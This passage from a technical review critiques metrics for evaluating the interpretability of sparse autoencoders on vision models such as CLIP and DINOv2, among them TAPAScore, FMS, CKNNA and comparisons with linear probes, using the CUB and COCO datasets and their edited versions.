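synCUB is therefore the less reliable set. In a blind recheck, the researchers rejected 10.7% of a sample of synCUB pairs that the classifier had passed. They also rejected 20.7% of a sample of flagged pairs, although the first review had removed only about 8% of the flagged ones. If these rates hold for the whole set, roughly one synCUB pair in eight is still faulty.

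### Scoring the response to an edit

The *Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score* (TAPAScore) measures whether coalitions switch in the right direction. Each synCUB edit adds one attribute and removes another. For the coalition matched to the added attribute, a pair counts as +1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if the edit switches it off, and 0 if nothing changes. The average over all pairs is Δ_add. The same calculation for the removed attribute gives Δ_rem, and

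TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose ten edits each turn a solid belly into a striped one. If the "striped belly" coalition switches on in six pairs, off in one and stays the same in three, Δ_add is (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. If the "solid belly" coalition switches off in four pairs and on in one, Δ_rem is (1 − 4)/10 = −0.3. The TAPAScore is then 0.8, out of a possible 2. On synCOCO, where nothing is added, Δ_add is zero and the maximum is 1, so scores from the two sets aren't comparable.

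This test checks which parts of an image a latent depends on. If the "striped belly" coalition relies on the bird's head, painting stripes on the belly should not change the coalition's response, and the score will be low.

A coalition can score highly without being specific to its matched concept. One of the coalitions matched to "orange upperparts" responded most strongly to birds with orange plumage, but in three of its top four images the orange was on the underparts. Such a coalition would pass a test that paints a bird's back orange. Detecting the problem requires painting the belly orange and checking that the coalition stays inactive.

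Klotz and colleagues measure unselective changes separately, as the share of coalitions for untouched attributes that an edit switches on or off. The share averaged 0.21 on synCUB and 0.12 on synCOCO. They call these values low and conclude that unselective changes cannot explain the high TAPAScores. That conclusion is reasonable, because random switching in both directions cancels out in the TAPAScore.

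But 0.21 is not low as a measure of entanglement. If the average covers all of CUB's attributes, editing one attribute switched about 65 other coalitions. On synCOCO, removing one kind of object switched about nine of the other 79. The image editor may cause some of this, and so may TopK's fixed budget, because when one latent drops out, another can take its place. A useful control would be to have Flux2 redraw each photograph without changing any attribute and count how many coalitions still switch.

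### Which scores recognise an untrained SAE

Any score of interpretability should be lower for an SAE with random weights than for a trained one. Klotz and colleagues used this as a sanity check, comparing trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with purely random activations. All of these results are for CLIP:

| Score | Untrained SAE | Random activations |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
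| TAPAScore | Near zero | Near zero |
| Monosemanticity score (MS) | Little change | Little change |
| Feature monosemanticity score (FMS) | Little change on CUB, lower on COCO | Little change on CUB, lower on COCO |
| Neighbourhood alignment (CKNNA) | Higher | Lower |

The result for MS applies to its average over all latents. Pach and colleagues designed MS for single latents, and their user study supports using it to compare two latents when their scores differ widely. The check is therefore evidence against ranking whole SAEs by average MS, as many papers do, but not against using MS to pick out a few very consistent latents.

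CKNNA compares the nearest neighbours of each image before and after encoding. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) used it to check how well an SAE's code preserves the structure of CLIP's activations. In its experiments, using more latents per image raised CKNNA, from 0.76 for a TopK SAE with 64 active latents to 0.87 for one with 256. An untrained SAE should also score well, because multiplying vectors by a large random matrix roughly preserves the distances between them. So although CKNNA may be a good measure of preservation, it doesn't show whether any latent has a meaning.

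The failure of FMS is more surprising because FMS uses concept labels. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, developed it for language models, using decision trees that predict a concept from the latents. It combines three quantities:

- *Capacity* is the accuracy of the single best latent.
- *Local disentanglement* is twice the drop in accuracy when that latent is removed and the next best takes over.
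- *Global disentanglement* is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from using more latents.

FMS = capacity × (local + global)/2

In one example, the best latent of an SAE for the language model Llama 3 has an accuracy of 0.75. Without that latent, accuracy falls only to 0.70, so the local part of FMS is 0.10. The global part is 0.79, and the overall FMS is about 0.34.

The formula gives useless latents a fairly high score. If no latent carries any information and the labels are balanced, the best one has an accuracy of 0.5. Removing it doesn't change the accuracy, so the local part is 0. Adding others doesn't improve the accuracy, so the global part is 1. FMS is then 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25, close to the average of 0.27 for the ordinary SAEs that Härle and colleagues tested. With unbalanced labels, useless latents score even higher. If an attribute appears in 10% of images, always answering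 "absent" is 90% accurate, which gives an FMS of 0.45. This could explain the result on CUB, where many attributes are rare and hard to detect.

Scores for language-model SAEs have similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six tests from a standard suite. Two of them, which measure the effect of switching latents off, gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained, at least in some settings. The most reliable test, which is similar to coalition matching, predicts labels from a few latents across 113 datasets. Even that test was poor at separating variants of the same design. On several other tests, the best of four variants was different for each of three training seeds. The smaller differences between SAE types in vision may be just as unreliable.

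An untrained SAE is also a weaker baseline than the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues. In language models, the partly random SAEs scored 0.69 on predicting labels from a few latents and 0.73 on editing facts, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. Klotz and colleagues did not include this control, so it isn't known whether matching and TAPAScore would distinguish fully trained SAEs from partly random ones.

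### Larger dictionaries match better but respond less

For CLIP, the effect of dictionary size depended on the type of SAE:

| SAE | Match with CUB labels | Response to synCUB edits | Response to synCOCO edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Best at 2,048 latents | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls beyond about 1,000 |
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Follows the matching score | Falls beyond about 1,000 |
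| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Follows the matching score | Best at 2,048, but low overall |
| JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

On COCO, the match with the labels improved with size for every type and then levelled off, mostly between 512 and 1,024 latents. The response to edits usually declined after that. In TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents, a moderate number of active latents, 16 or 32, gave the best balance between the two scores.

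The divergence is clearest for TopK on CUB, probably because a large dictionary has room for narrow latents that detect one species or one kind of scene. Three species latents together can match "striped belly" quite well if those species have striped bellies. But after an edit removes the stripes, the bird still looks like its species, so the latents stay on.

Researchers could skip the expensive edited photographs if matching predicted the response to edits. On synCUB, it partly did, as the two scores were positively correlated across all combinations of SAE type and size, most strongly for FBMP with F0.5. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero for FBMP and negative for single latents. The paper's summary that the two scores largely agree therefore describes the results for birds better than those for everyday scenes.

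Klotz and colleagues conclude that large dictionaries can reduce interpretability and that moderate sizes are best. For CUB, this result may have more to do with the small amount of data. With 5,994 training images and 32 active latents per image, each of 4,096 latents is active on an average of only 47 images. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also reconstructed unseen CUB images less well as they grew, a sign of overfitting. Applying the same advice to an SAE trained on millions of patches would be risky.

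The COCO results are harder to dismiss because reconstruction kept improving with size while the response to edits got worse. But the decline was mild with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs for that model kept improving with size on synCUB, so the choice of vision model also matters.

BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs matched CUB's labels best when they had fewer latents than CLIP's activations have dimensions. Dictionaries that small cannot separate more concepts than there are dimensions, although doing so was the main reason for using SAEs. They may match the labels well because many of the 312 bird attributes are correlated. But TopK and JumpReLU SAEs matched the labels best when they had more latents than dimensions.

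### What the labels and edits miss

Both scores depend on the labels, since a TAPAScore is meaningless if the coalition belongs to a different concept. CUB's labels are noisy. Saralajew and colleagues point out that only one crowd worker annotated each image, and that workers sometimes marked the colour of a body or tail that was not visible in the image.

Label noise like this lowers the F1 score of even a perfect latent. Suppose 10 of 100 birds have striped bellies, and annotators mark 8 of them plus 5 others by mistake. A latent that is on for exactly the 10 striped bellies has an F1 of 16/23, or 0.70. Klotz and colleagues show a real case, where a coalition for striped breasts picked out visibly striped birds that lacked the label.

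Rare concepts cause a different failure. None of the top four images for "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts. The researchers suggest that CUB has too few examples of this concept for an SAE to learn it.

Binarising also discards how strongly a latent responds. Suppose a latent has a strength of 0.2 on 60 plain bellies and 3 on 40 striped ones. With a threshold of 1 it would detect stripes perfectly, but with a threshold of zero it is on for all 100 birds and has an F1 of 0.57. In the edit test, a fall from 3 to 0.2 would count as no change.

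Klotz and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a latent whose strength separates several concepts is not properly disentangled. They also tried a matching method that uses strengths, and its coalitions responded less well to edits at nearly every dictionary size. But TAPAScore itself treats latents as on or off, which favours a method that selects them the same way. Strength can also carry useful information about a single concept, such as how boldly a belly is striped or how long a beard is.

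Editing artefacts are a concern mainly for synCOCO. If redrawn photographs tended to switch latents off regardless of content, Δ_add and Δ_rem would both fall on synCUB, and the subtraction would cancel the effect. On synCOCO only removals count, so the same tendency would raise the score. The near-zero result for the untrained SAE suggests that the effect is small, but trained latents may be more sensitive to unnatural textures. Something about the edited images did affect the ResNet-50 classifier, whose F1, pooled over all labels, fell from 0.63 on original COCO images to 0.42 on the edited ones.

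The reverse test in *From Activation to Intervention*, which edits a latent and reconstructs the image, needs neither labels nor edited photographs. To check whether the reconstructions help, Gu, Beattie and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, evidence about a latent and asked which of two similar photographs activated it more. The results for SAEs on DINOv3, where guessing would give 50%, were:

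| Evidence | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 59.0% | 74.1% |
| Most activating images | 64.3% | 74.7% |
| Most and least activating images | 70.3% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus reconstructions | 71.4% | 76.2% |

Contrasting images helped much more than reconstructions did. With all the evidence, the model was still wrong on more than a quarter of the bird pairs. Many latents for birds therefore remain hard to interpret, even when interpretation isn't limited to a fixed list of attributes.

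### The gap to a linear probe

To get an upper bound, Klotz and colleagues trained a linear probe for each attribute on the original activations and scored its yes-or-no predictions in the same way. On CUB, every SAE, whatever its size, matched the labels much less closely than the probes did. Noisy labels can't explain much of this gap, because the probes were scored against the same labels.

Much of the missing information is probably spread over many latents. In the language models that Härle and colleagues studied, an ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to predict a concept as well as one latent trained for that concept. A coalition of three latents is also at a disadvantage because a probe can weigh every number in the activation, use negative weights and set its own threshold. Fitting a probe to just three latents would show how much of the gap comes from the SAE and how much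 from the matching rule.

The probe is the better choice for someone who has labels for "striped belly" and only wants to detect it, because it is simpler and more accurate. It might be detecting the species instead of the belly, but edited pairs can test this as easily for a probe as for an SAE. An SAE is more useful for finding concepts that nobody labelled.

The potential advantage of a hybrid is in editing concepts rather than detecting them. In CB-SAE, for instance, each supervised latent detects its concept through one row of an encoder, so it is a linear probe with extra constraints. It can approach the performance of an ordinary probe trained on the same labels, but there is little reason to expect it to do better. However, it also has an atom for editing the concept, in a dictionary where other latents represent the rest.

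The *guided SAEs* of Härle and colleagues give some evidence on this for language models. They reserve one latent for each concept and add a loss that pushes it towards 1 on text with the label and towards 0 on other text, while the remaining latents learn to reconstruct. The concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information. The accuracy of the best latent rose from 0.70 to 0.86, and average FMS from 0.27 to 0.52. Each concept's reserved latent was also the most informative one for that concept.

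They then steered Llama 3 to reduce toxicity and private information and to write more like Shakespeare. The success rate averages a classifier's score for the concept and a language model's rating of the text. DiffVec derives its directions from labelled examples without an SAE:

| Method | Toxicity | Shakespeare | Both | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
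| DiffVec | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Guided SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The guided SAE did at least as well as DiffVec everywhere. Its advantage was largest for private information, where it had to handle 24 concepts at once, but negligible for toxicity and absent when steering both concepts together. Part of the gain may come from a rule that adjusts the strength of each edit according to how much of the concept is already present, which a probe could also supply.

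As of early December 2026, no matching scores or TAPAScores appear to have been published for SLiCC, Concept-SAE, CB-SAE or any other method that combines labels with a dictionary for vision models. Testing one of these methods would need a small change to the procedure, because FBMP searches the whole dictionary for the latents that best fit a label and could select a free latent in place of a supervised one that had failed. The test should use only the latent that training assigned to "striped belly", and compare its response to the edited birds with that of a linear probe trained on the same labels.
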